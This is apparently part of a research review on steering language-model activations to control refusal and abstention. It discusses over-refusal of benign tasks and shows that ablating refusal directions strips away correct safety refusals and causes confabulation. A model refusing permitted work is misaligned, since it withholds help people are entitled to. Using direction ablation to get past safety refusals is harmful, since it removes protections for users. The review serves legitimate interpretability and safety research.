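The most important distinction in practice is between refusals a model should make and those it should not. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied it in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* by placing sensitive text inside harmless tasks, such as asking Llama-3.1-8B to classify the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" They count any refusal of such a task as over-refusal, whatever the text says. This includes refusing to translate a question about producing chlorine gas at home, though some people would consider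 that refusal correct.

They computed one direction from refused harmful prompts and another from refused benign ones, in both cases subtracting the activations for answered benign prompts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at a later layer. This is higher than the 0.10 that Joad and colleagues found for a similar contrast, but still far from 1. At the middle layers, the model's activations grouped mainly by task. Refused benign prompts lay close to the answered prompts for the same task rather than in a separate region for refusals. The direction from answered to refused prompts also varied by task.

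If so, using a single direction for all tasks should correct over-refusal only by accident, and the ablation results fit this prediction. Maskey and colleagues compared ablating the harmful-refusal direction with task-conditioned steering, which uses a different intervention for each harmless task.

| | Mistaken refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before intervention | 55% | 65% |
| Harmful-refusal direction ablated | 25% | 20% |
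| Task-conditioned steering | 0% | 30% |

Ablation removed 30 percentage points of mistaken refusals and 45 points of correct ones, so by this count it did more harm than good. Task-conditioned steering removed all the mistaken refusals and 35 points of correct ones. This result is much better, but the steering was still not selective, because it removed more than half of the correct refusals, which are the guard cell here.

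These figures come from single runs on a small sample. All 48 mistaken refusals in the original dataset came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. Maskey and colleagues later extended the dataset to 12 tasks and repeated the geometric analysis on two more models. On Llama, a single direction captured 80% of the variation among the directions for separate tasks for refusals of harmful requests, but only 47% for mistaken refusals. The gap was much smaller on Qwen2.5-7B (79% against 75%) and Gemma-3-4B (74% against 67%). On Gemma, the directions for correct and mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.90. The case for treating over-refusal task by task is therefore strong only for Llama, which is also the only model in the comparison of interventions.

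### How many directions can share one trade-off

Different directions can have similar effects on the refusal rate because they overlap. Son and colleagues split each of their two directions into a part along the line midway between them and a remainder at right angles to it. If both directions have length one and their cosine similarity is c, the lengths of the two parts are

common part = √((1 + c)/2), remainder = √((1 − c)/2).

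For c = 0.75, near the middle of their results, the common part is 0.94 and the remainder is 0.35. For 0.55, the average similarity between Joad and colleagues' directions, the common part is 0.88 and the remainder is 0.47. Adding either direction from a pair with similarity 0.55 at strength α therefore moves the activation by 0.88α along the same line. If refusal depends mainly on how far the activation has moved along that line, for example by crossing a threshold, the two directions will produce nearly the same trade-off, although their remainders can still change the wording.

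The formula does not prove that the common part causes refusal, because two directions at right angles would each have a common part of 0.71 even if they were unrelated. Evidence about cause has to come from the steering experiments.

Directions at right angles can both control refusal, too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They trained each direction so that adding it made a model refuse harmless requests, ablating it stopped the model refusing harmful ones, and ablating it left responses to harmless requests almost unchanged. They then looked for whole sets of such directions. Given several directions b₁, …, bₙ at right angles to one another, a cone contains every combination

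r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ negative and at least one above zero.

In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in which sampled directions controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that safety refusal is one-dimensional, because they asked how many directions are needed at once, whereas a cone shows how many different directions would each control refusal alone.

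Two refusal directions that are perpendicular at one layer can still affect each other, because later layers can combine them. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular directions, activations in later layers also aligned less with the other. Both directions may therefore feed the same later process, so they could produce the same behaviour even though they share no component at the layer where steering acts. Using a stricter search, the researchers found several directions that barely affected one another in this way. Each additional direction affected refusal less, but the effects partly added up, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism.

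These mechanisms need not correspond to different kinds of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction on the same target responses, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The training also rewarded each direction for making the model refuse harmless requests, so only directions that were blunt in this sense could enter the cone. We therefore can't infer from the cone's number of dimensions whether a selective direction exists.

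Their results do show that the trade-off is not fixed. On XSTest, the optimised directions produced more refusals of unsafe prompts than the difference of means did at any given rate of over-refusal. Ablating them also lowered scores less on TruthfulQA, where ablation had consistently lowered scores in the earlier experiments. On Gemma-2-9B, ablating the difference of means reduced the score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction reduced it to 56.7. The similar curves that Joad and colleagues found for their 11 directions may therefore be partly due to the method that produced them all, as well as to how the models represent refusal.

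## Does steering towards "I don't know" stop only the wrong answers?

Abstention is a clearer test of whether steering is blunt than safety refusal, because people can disagree about whether a model should refuse a borderline request, but it is usually clear whether a factual answer is right. Researchers can therefore count both the wrong answers that steering prevents and the right ones it suppresses. In most experiments so far, steering a model towards "I don't know" has affected questions it should answer as well as those it shouldn't. Some results suggest that abstention depends on more specific internal signals than a general readiness to refuse, but these signals follow the model's confidence more closely than whether its answers are correct.

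Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. If steering makes it abstain on 200 of them regardless of whether its answer was right, it avoids about 80 wrong answers and loses about 120 right ones. Its accuracy on the remaining 800 is still 60%. If 180 of the 200 abstentions replaced wrong answers instead, accuracy on the rest would rise to 72.5%.

Such a test can define its cells by whether a question is answerable or by whether the unsteered model answers it correctly. Answerable questions that the model gets wrong are guard prompts under the first definition and targets under the second. Most of the experiments use answerability, so some of the abstentions they count as errors may have prevented a wrong answer.

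### A good detector that steers bluntly

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025, *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*) gave models a passage and a question, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. They computed difference-of-means directions between unanswerable and answerable questions in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, using four datasets.

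They first used each direction as a detector. They scored each question by the dot product of its activation with the direction, and classified it as unanswerable if the score was above a threshold. On new questions from the same dataset, the average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 83.7% on Llama and 82.4% on Gemma. A trained probe did slightly better, at 86.5% and 87.8%. But on a different dataset, the share of unanswerable questions that the probe detected fell by 30.2% on average, compared with 7.4% for the direction.

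Some of the detector's apparent mistakes were errors in the data. Of 100 misclassified questions that the researchers checked by hand, 26 had the wrong label. One asked where in the body the ileum is and was labeled "unanswerable", although the passage described the ileum as the last part of the small intestine.

Lavi and colleagues then added the direction while the models ran. The table gives abstention rates averaged over the datasets and both models.

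| Steering strength | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2.0 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

At +2.0, the models abstained on almost every question, including those whose answer was in the passage. At −2.0, they abstained on few answerable questions but tried to answer about four in five of the unanswerable ones.

A direction that separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones well can still push the model towards "I don't know" on both. Adding α times a direction of length one raises every activation's score along that direction by α. Suppose a typical unanswerable question scores 1.5 and a typical answerable one scores 0.5, so a threshold of 1 separates them. Adding 2 times the direction raises the scores to 3.5 and 2.5. The gap between them is the same, but both are now above the threshold. This example is simplified,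 because the model may not apply a single threshold to the score. Using the score to choose which prompts to steer would be a different intervention from adding the same vector to every prompt.

Lavi and colleagues' selection method may also have favoured blunt directions. They picked the candidate that most increased the probability of a reply starting with the first token of "unanswerable", averaged over a validation set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. A candidate that induced abstention on every question would therefore score higher than one that did so only where appropriate. They also measured the steering effects on validation questions, and steering may be somewhat selective at strengths weaker than an extreme one such as +2.0. Still, abstention rose sharply on both kinds of question as the strength increased.

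### Less bias or fewer answers?

Steering meant for another purpose can also cause abstention. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied steering meant to reduce stereotyping on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. One BBQ question asks who probably has an okay memory, and the options are "my son", "my grandma" and "can't be determined". In the ambiguous version of a question, the context does not settle the answer, so the "unknown" option is correct. In the disambiguated version, the context identifies the right person or group.

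BBQ gives a separate bias score for each version. The score for ambiguous questions is

s = c × (2p − 1),

where c is the share of questions for which the model chooses a person or group, and p is the share of those choices that follow the stereotype. If a model answers 90% of the questions and follows the stereotype in 60% of its answers, its score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If it then answers only 45% of them, with the same preference, its score falls to 0.09. The score for disambiguated questions leaves out "unknown" choices altogether, so it doesn't show whether the model has stopped answering questions it should answer.

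Li and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between activations on stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, then removed it from Qwen2.5-7B's activations. The ambiguous score fell in all 11 of the test's categories, which would normally count as reduced bias. The disambiguated score fell in only eight and rose for age and religion.

The religion results show how the ambiguous score can mislead. The score barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.072, because the model answered fewer of the ambiguous questions (48.5%, down from 84.5%) but followed the stereotype in a larger share of its answers. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives 2p − 1, where p is the share of answers that followed the stereotype. This value rose from 0.089 to 0.148, so p rose from about 54% to 57%.

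For six categories, the researchers also took 250 questions of each version and counted how many switched to "unknown".

| Category | Disambiguated questions switched | Ambiguous questions switched |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 83.2% | 79.6% |
| Gender identity | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| Physical appearance | 4.4% | 13.6% |
| Disability status | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| Age | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Nationality | 2.8% | 3.2% |
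| All six | 20.8% | 23.1% |

Steering was partly selective outside the religion and gender identity categories. In the other four categories combined, the model switched to "I don't know" on 7.8% of ambiguous questions and 2.2% of disambiguated ones, where the context gave the answer. The overall figures suggest that steering made the model abstain almost as often on disambiguated questions as on ambiguous ones, but religion and gender identity account for 290 of the 312 disambiguated questions that switched.

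After steering, the model got only 8.4% of the disambiguated religion questions right, while the unsteered average across categories was 48.4%. Since the unsteered model was wrong about half the time on average, some of the switches to "I don't know" must have replaced wrong answers, and those did not lower accuracy.

The size of these effects is uncertain. On the full set of age questions, the same intervention raised the "unknown" rate on ambiguous questions from 2.1% to 34.8%, far more than the 4.4% in the table. The intervention was also extreme, and Li and colleagues describe it as a stress test. It subtracted each activation's component along the direction eight times, instead of once as in ordinary ablation, which left a component seven times as large in the opposite direction. This damaged the model's general abilities. In one set of runs, its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell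 from 54.5% to 31.8%.

Across 99 combinations of settings, the change in how often the model answered explained a median of 4% of the fall in stereotyped choices. It explained more than half of the fall in 17% of the combinations and more than 100% of it in 11%, so the problem is serious in some settings but not typical. The problem can also occur without steering. An instruction to abstain when unsure raised the "unknown" rate on ambiguous age questions from 2.1% to 23.4%, and stereotyped choices fell from 52.1% to 32.4%.

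In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, steering hardly changed how often the model answered in five of six categories, but the disambiguated score fell in all six. This shows that a similar direction can change a model's preference without making it abstain. A score of zero means no preference and a negative score means a preference against the stereotype, so a lower score is not always less biased. In five of the six categories, the score ended up further from zero than it started.

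### A direction built to leave "unknown" alone

Li and colleagues propose a direction designed to change preference but not abstention. For each option, they compute a gradient, which is the direction in activation space that raises the model's score for that option fastest. They then subtract the gradient for the stereotyped answer from the gradient for the non-stereotyped one to get a vector g, and remove the part of g that lies along the gradient for "unknown":

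w = g − (u·g) u,

where u is the "unknown" gradient scaled to length one. This is directional ablation applied to the steering direction itself. A small enough step along w should leave the score for "unknown" unchanged, although a large step may not.

On question templates that the researchers had not used to compute the directions, the original direction raised the "unknown" rate by 7.1 percentage points, while the new one lowered it by 0.5. Accuracy on disambiguated questions was 48.3% without steering, 45.8% with the original direction and 49.3% with the new one. The new direction also did much less damage to general ability. In this comparison, MMLU accuracy fell to 53.8% with the new direction and to 42.5% with the original.

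The reported gain in preference is less convincing. Li and colleagues found that the new direction reduced stereotyped choices by an average of 1.6 points through its effect on preference, four times as much as the original. But the original direction's average is small because large effects in different categories cancelled out, ranging from a fall of 16 points for disability status to a rise of 28 for socioeconomic status. Ignoring sign, it changed preference by about 10 points per category, compared with about 3 for the new direction. Part of the new direction's advantage may therefore come from being a gentler intervention.

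In a test on age questions, directions built from the same gradients with no constraint, or with a different one, had the same effect on the "unknown" rate, so the constraint did not produce the improvement. The improvement seems to come from using gradients of the model's choices instead of differences between average activations. On Llama, which had little unwanted abstention to correct, the new direction made the preference results worse.

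### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and human values

Itai and colleagues built matched prompts that allow a cleaner test of whether one kind of abstention can change without the others. They computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and requests that conflict with human values, using 64 pairs for each, then tested the directions on 128 new pairs of each kind.

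Adding a direction in Qwen3-4B's middle layers made the model abstain more often on ambiguous questions and questions about fictional things, as intended. For example, when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model confidently gave a wrong date. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. But adding each of the three directions also increased abstention on the answerable counterparts. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect in a single run, so the increase was not just a response to any disturbance. Matching the prompts had increased the directions' effect without making them selective.

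Subtracting the directions affected the other kinds of abstention unevenly. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less on questions about fictional things, but it still refused harmful requests. Subtracting either of the other two directions reduced all three kinds of abstention. For example, the unsteered model responded that it did not recall a character named Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, but with the human-values direction subtracted, it made up an actress who played her. Itai and colleagues warn that reducing unnecessary abstention could weaken safety behaviour in the same way.

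These results conflict with earlier ones about how similar the directions are. The most effective directions for missing knowledge and human values had a cosine similarity of only 0.19, and the ambiguity direction had similarities of 0.16 and 0.09 with these two. Son and colleagues concluded instead that refusals for missing knowledge and safety share a dominant direction. The 0.19 compares directions from two different layers, which may explain part of the disagreement. The models and prompts also differed.

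The two studies agree more about behaviour. Both found that steering along the direction for one reason to abstain can change whether a model abstains for another, so a low cosine similarity does not guarantee separate effects. With a similarity of 0.19, a push of 16 along one direction is also a push of about 3 along the other. Later layers could also combine the two signals, as they seem to do with perpendicular refusal directions.

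Itai and colleagues judged only whether a reply was an abstention, not whether an answer was correct. A rise in abstention on answerable questions could therefore include some questions the model would have answered incorrectly.

### Does abstention follow what the model knows?

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) sorted answers by correctness. Of 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B got 235 right and 402 wrong, and declined to answer 147. All the questions it declined were about events after its training data ended. It answered all 296 questions about earlier facts, but got only 47.3% of them right. Its refusals followed the date in the question rather than whether it could answer correctly, so a direction computed from them may partly represent recency.

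Steering the model towards refusal made most of its wrong answers open like refusals, but only about a third of those openings led to complete refusals. In the rest, the model still answered. Making it start with the same words without steering produced the same proportion of complete refusals. Measures based on the first token can therefore greatly overstate how much steering increases abstention. Three ways of finding the direction, including a probe, gave directions 50° to 81° apart, and all of them had this effect.

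Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the right answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how a reply opens rather than the knowledge behind it. The steering was selective in one sense, but keeping the right answers was an easy test because the model was already answering those questions. Steering towards refusal without losing right answers is harder.

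One way to do this might be to steer along a signal of the model's confidence in its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a direction from 25 questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weaker. The model abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered towards low confidence. Steering worked mainly by shifting probability between the answers and the option to abstain, rather than by changing how the model used its confidence to decide.

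The model had answered all 50 of those questions correctly, so the direction does not represent the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers also defined confidence partly by how close the model was to abstaining. The direction may therefore represent readiness to abstain as much as an estimate of whether the answer is correct.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated these two possibilities. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained probes on activations taken just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen abstention above a randomly chosen shown answer 94%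 of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01.

At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were only 0.68 for the later decision and 0.53 for correctness. At least on these questions, steering at that point would be based on little information about whether the answer would be right.

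Kumaran also computed two confidence directions, one from the models' verbal confidence ratings and one from the probabilities they assigned to their answers, and then removed from each the part that lay along the other. Steering Gemma 4 along either of the resulting directions changed how often it abstained. With the verbal direction, steering towards low confidence clearly increased abstention, while steering towards high confidence reduced it only slightly, probably because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

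These experiments show that a direction tied to confidence in a particular answer can control abstention, without using any contrast between harmful and harmless requests. They don't show that the added abstentions fall on wrong answers, because Kumaran measured only the overall abstention rate on 200 test questions. The nearly right angle between the probes is a reason for doubt, since a push along the decision direction alone would not raise abstention more for wrong answers than for right ones. Unsteered models already abstain somewhat more often after wrong answers. Among those that answered without reasoning first, the difference was 3 to 22 percentage points.

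Confidence based on answer probabilities may be more promising for selective steering. In the same non-reasoning models, it distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence expressed in words. But a better signal of correctness would not by itself make steering selective, because steering along a direction that detects unanswerable questions can still make a model abstain on nearly all questions.

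## Why does one direction change so many responses at once?

A refusal direction might change many responses at once for four reasons, which may all apply together. The contrast used to find the direction mixes refusal with other features, and adding the direction raises every prompt's tendency to be refused by roughly the same amount. These two explanations follow mathematically from simple assumptions, and experiments partly support both. The direction also seems to act after the model has judged whether a request is harmful, though the experimental evidence for this is indirect. Finally, later layers may respond to the direction differently at different strengths, but the idea that this matters for refusal is still a conjecture.

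### What a difference of means contains

Suppose that each activation is a sum of vectors, one for every feature the prompt has, plus some noise. The difference of means is then

r = (p₁ − q₁) f₁ + (p₂ − q₂) f₂ + …,

where f₁ is the vector for the first feature, and p₁ and q₁ are the shares of the two prompt sets that have it. A feature that is equally common in both sets cancels out. Every other feature stays in r, in proportion to the gap in its frequency.

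For example, suppose that harm adds (4, 0) to an activation, and that phrasing a request as a command adds (0, 4). If 80% of the harmful prompts are commands but only 30% of the harmless ones are, then

r = 1.0 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 4) = (4, 2).

Adding r to a harmless question moves it all the way to "harmful" and halfway from "question" to "command". The direction is also misleading when used to detect harm. Being harmful raises a prompt's dot product with r by 16, and being a command raises it by 8, so a harmless command looks half as harmful as a harmful question.

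Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how a confound in the examples affects a steering vector. They built vectors for ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, once from examples with a natural mix of topics and once from the same number of examples with about 90% on one topic. With the skewed examples, a vector built from averages had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction. Its steering score, which combines concept expression, fluency and instruction following, fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale up to 2. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583, so that component caused the loss. The skew was extreme and the experiment did not involve refusal, so the size of the problem in a typical refusal direction is unknown.

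Matching the two sets of prompts in topic and wording removes this kind of confound, but it can't separate harm from refusal. If the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, the frequency gap is 1 for both features, and r contains both in full. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found such a mixture when it split difference-of-means vectors into parts with more consistent meanings. A vector built to represent unsafe content contained directions for rejection, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

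A similar problem arises when models judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model's mistakes fall mostly in one class, a vector from contrasting its successes and failures will capture a preference for one label, and not necessarily better reasoning. Using the first principal component (the direction along which the contrasts vary most) instead of the difference of means led to the same failure.

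Mixed contrasts can't be the whole explanation, though. Itai and colleagues matched their prompts closely, and their abstention directions still made the model abstain on answerable questions.

### Why the best detector is not the best steering direction

A probe might seem to solve the problem, because it gives less weight to features that vary a lot within each set, such as commands in the example above. But it can also bring in features that do not differ between the sets at all. The linear discriminant, a probe with a simple formula, is

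w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each set. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records harm but also rises with the prompt's length, and the second records only length. Harmful and harmless prompts are equally long on average, so the difference of means is (4, 0). If the variances within each set are 2 and 1 and the covariance is 1, the formula gives w = (4, −4). Subtracting the second coordinate cancels the effect of length on the first, which makes w a better detector of harm. But adding w to an activation pushes it as far towards "short" as towards "harmful".

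Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters. They built a series of directions that runs from a probe to the difference of means,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for covariance, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They tested the series on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To compare directions fairly, they applied each one at the strength that changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

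In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions that best steered the model were closer to the difference of means than the directions that best detected the concept. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, though, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did.

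Part of the explanation is a derivation showing that when a linear discriminant's score rises across natural prompts, the activations move on average along the difference of means, not along the probe itself. If the model's behaviour responds only to movement along the difference of means, the effect of any other direction depends on its cosine similarity to that difference and on how far the model can be steered along it without exceeding the permitted side effect. Sadeghi and Becker's predictions on this basis closely matched the shape of the measured curves, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but were less accurate for individual values. For truthfulness, they predicted that a direction near the best probe would have 38% of the effect of the difference of means in Llama and 33% in Gemma. The measured values were 21% and 64%.

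For sentiment, some directions between the two ends steered 27–56% better than the difference of means. Much of this advantage disappeared when the directions came from the same kind of text that was later steered. The main finding, that good detectors make weaker steering directions, still held. But it provides little evidence about selectivity, because a direction can change the intended behaviour efficiently and still change it on the wrong prompts.

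### Equal shifts keep prompts in the same order

Suppose a model refuses whenever a score s = w·h is above zero, where w is now whatever direction the model itself uses to decide. Adding αr to the activation gives

s′ = w·(h + αr) = s + α(w·r).

Steering adds the same amount to every prompt's score, so the prompts stay in the same order. For example, an unsteered model might answer three prompts: a harmful request that scores −1.0, a borderline benign request that scores −0.8, and an ordinary benign request that scores −3.0.

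| Shift in score | Harmful (−1.0) | Borderline benign (−0.8) | Ordinary benign (−3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| 0.9 | Answered | Refused | Answered |
| 1.5 | Refused | Refused | Answered |
| 3.5 | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Making the model refuse the harmful request takes a shift of more than 1.0, while 0.8 is enough for the borderline one, so any shift that makes it refuse the first also makes it refuse the second. A test with only ordinary benign prompts in its guard cell would miss this, because a shift of 1.5 would look selective.

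Raising every score by 1.5 has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 1.5. Steering can therefore only move the model along its existing trade-off curve between refusing more harmful prompts and refusing fewer benign ones. The direction r affects the result only through w·r, which determines how strongly you have to steer to get a given shift. If this account were exactly right, all refusal directions would give the same curve.

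Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgements, provides a way to test this. Let H be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and F the share of benign ones. Two quantities summarise its behaviour:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a refusal rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model's refusals distinguish harmful from benign prompts. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the model is to refuse. For a model that refuses 69% of harmful prompts and 16% of benign ones, z gives about 0.5 and −1.0, so d′ is 1.5 and c is 0.25. Raising every score by one standard deviation increases the refusal rates to 93% and 50%, which lowers c to −0.75 but leaves d′ at 1.5.

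### Does real steering move only the threshold?

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to the related decision of whether a model should act, for example by calling a software tool, or hold back. They steered five models towards acting and tested them on 600 examples, half of which needed a tool call. Mistral-Small-24B called a tool in 55% of the examples, up from 37%, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points. In four of the five models, steering increased both correct and unnecessary calls.

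These results alone are weak evidence that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged, because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. They found stronger evidence by training four models to imitate their own steered copies. On outside benchmarks, the criterion moved towards acting every time, while AUROC, which measures how well the models rank the examples, changed by at most 0.02.

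Dong and colleagues also tried adding a constant to the model's score for the answer that meant acting. When they chose the constant for each benchmark the same way they had chosen the steering strength, it worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons. We would expect this if steering only moved a threshold on these questions. Most of the benchmarks required a "yes" or "no" answer, so some of the shift was a preference for the word "yes".

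The work above did not look at harmful requests, but *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies signal detection to refusal. It finds that system prompts also affect a model's criterion, or threshold for refusing, more than its sensitivity. Steering may therefore be only one of many easy ways to shift the threshold.

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) added a direction for fear to a model that judges from photographs whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. The share of unsafe buildings it flagged rose from 27.0% to 75.7%. The criterion fell by 1.515, but sensitivity (d′) also fell by 0.493, which a uniform shift would not cause. The reported values imply that false alarms rose from none to about 10 among the 28 other buildings. With so few buildings and no false alarms at first, the original d′ is very uncertain, so its fall could be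 noise.

### When an equal shift looks selective

A uniform shift first changes responses to the prompts nearest the threshold, so it can harm target and guard prompts unequally, depending on which are closer. Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on abstention illustrates this.

They used 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and collected six answers to each from the model: its standard answer and five random samples. They kept the questions where none of the six answers was correct. If the model's wrong standard answer came up in at most two of the five samples, they called it an uncertain error, and if it came up in at least four, a confident one. The table shows how much abstention rose, in percentage points, when they steered towards "unknown" along the difference of means. The last column shows the effect of steering along a random direction with the same side effect on neutral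 text.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44 | +5 | +7 | +7 |
| Qwen | +30 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Gemma | +18 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

The steering here was more selective than in most of the abstention results so far. In Gemma, it turned about 70 uncertain and confident errors into abstentions and lost only 5 of 644 correct answers. However, it had little effect on confident errors, and in Llama it replaced correct answers with abstentions at a slightly higher rate than confidently wrong ones.

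The pattern fits the threshold model if uncertain answers are close to the point where a language model abstains, and both correct answers and confident errors are further away. A stronger push along a random direction also affected uncertain errors much more than confident ones, so the pattern does not depend on a special direction for ignorance. Without steering, the models already abstained on 57–78% of the questions, and most of the "unknown" prompts used to compute the direction were questions like these. The direction therefore mainly contrasts questions the models decline with questions they answer correctly.

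Steering rarely corrected mistakes. On questions where the standard answer was wrong but one of the sampled answers was right, steering corrected 3–11% of the standard answers, while steering along a random direction corrected 6–9%.

Sadeghi and Becker also tried steering only the questions that a probe flagged as likely to have no correct answer. The shift then depends on the prompt, so it can change the order. In Llama, this reduced the extra abstention on correct answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. In Qwen, it reduced the extra abstention from 3 points to 0.8 and kept 84% of the gain. Gemma had almost no extra abstention on correct answers to reduce.

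### Why ablation can reorder prompts

Under directional ablation, the change in the score differs from prompt to prompt:

s′ = s − (r·h)(w·r).

If w·r = 1, ablating r lowers each request's score by its component along r. A harmful request with a score of 2.0 and a component of 3.0 would drop to −1.0, and the model would answer it. A benign request that the model wrongly refuses, with a score of 1.0 and a component of 0.5, would drop only to 0.5, and the model would still refuse it.

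Ablation can therefore produce a trade-off that isn't on the original curve, but the new trade-off may be worse. Harmful prompts will usually have the largest components along a direction built from them, so ablation changes them most, even though the model should still refuse them when the aim is to reduce over-refusal. This may be why Maskey and colleagues found that ablating such a direction removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. It could also explain why Gemma still refused many incomplete or impossible requests after a safety direction was removed, if those prompts have smaller components along it. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

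If r were exactly parallel to w, ablation would set every score to zero, and the model could no longer use that score to tell prompts apart.

### Where a single score fails

Real models are more complicated than this. A transformer rescales activations before each component uses them, so a fixed push has less effect on a large activation than on a small one. The steered activation then passes through more nonlinear layers.

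There may also be more than one score. Wang and colleagues ablated five directions and still could not suppress refusals that a prompt had asked for, which is hard to explain if all refusals depend on one quantity. In the results of Joad and colleagues, refusals of harmful and benign prompts mostly rose together, as a uniform shift predicts, but on Llama one direction for crime led to slightly more refusals of harmful prompts than another did, and to far fewer refusals of benign ones. That could not happen if every prompt had one fixed score and steering raised all the scores equally.

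The threshold model is therefore best treated as an approximation that holds for some directions over some range of strengths. Its most useful prediction is that adding a direction will make it hard to get the language model to refuse a harmful request while still answering a benign one that already scores higher for refusal. This is more likely because different kinds of refusal share features, so many directions change the same score.

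### Judging harm and producing a refusal

Where a direction acts in the computation may also matter. If a model first classifies a request as harmful or harmless and then uses that result to determine whether to refuse, steering the second step could make it refuse even requests it classified as harmless.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for two such steps in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They compared the activations of different prompts at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the template's marker tokens that follow it. At the end of the request, harmful prompts that the model would wrongly answer resembled other harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that it would wrongly refuse resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the prompts grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse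 them.

If this is right, over-refusal often happens even though the model's activations represent the request as harmless. A detector based on the activations at the end of the request classified 78.5–100% of the over-refused prompts as harmless, depending on the model.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. On Llama-2, the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. To test whether the directions have different effects, the researchers added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction switched its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

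This is good evidence that the two directions differ. It is weaker evidence that refusal steering leaves the judgement of harm untouched, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. Steering that made the request seem slightly more harmful to the model could still produce "No" if it also favoured words of refusal. The researchers describe the refusal direction as carrying mostly surface-level signals.

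The distinction between harmfulness and refusal helps explain how a model can refuse a request it has classed as harmless, but it doesn't imply that steering at an earlier position would be selective. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, close to the 100% reached with the refusal direction. Adding either direction to every prompt is indiscriminate. An earlier position could help an intervention that acts according to the model's judgement of harmfulness, since that judgement seems to be more accurate there.

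### How the push passes through attention

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces what happens to a refusal vector after it enters the residual stream. The results offer a mechanistic reason why the vector's effect might be nearly the same on every prompt.

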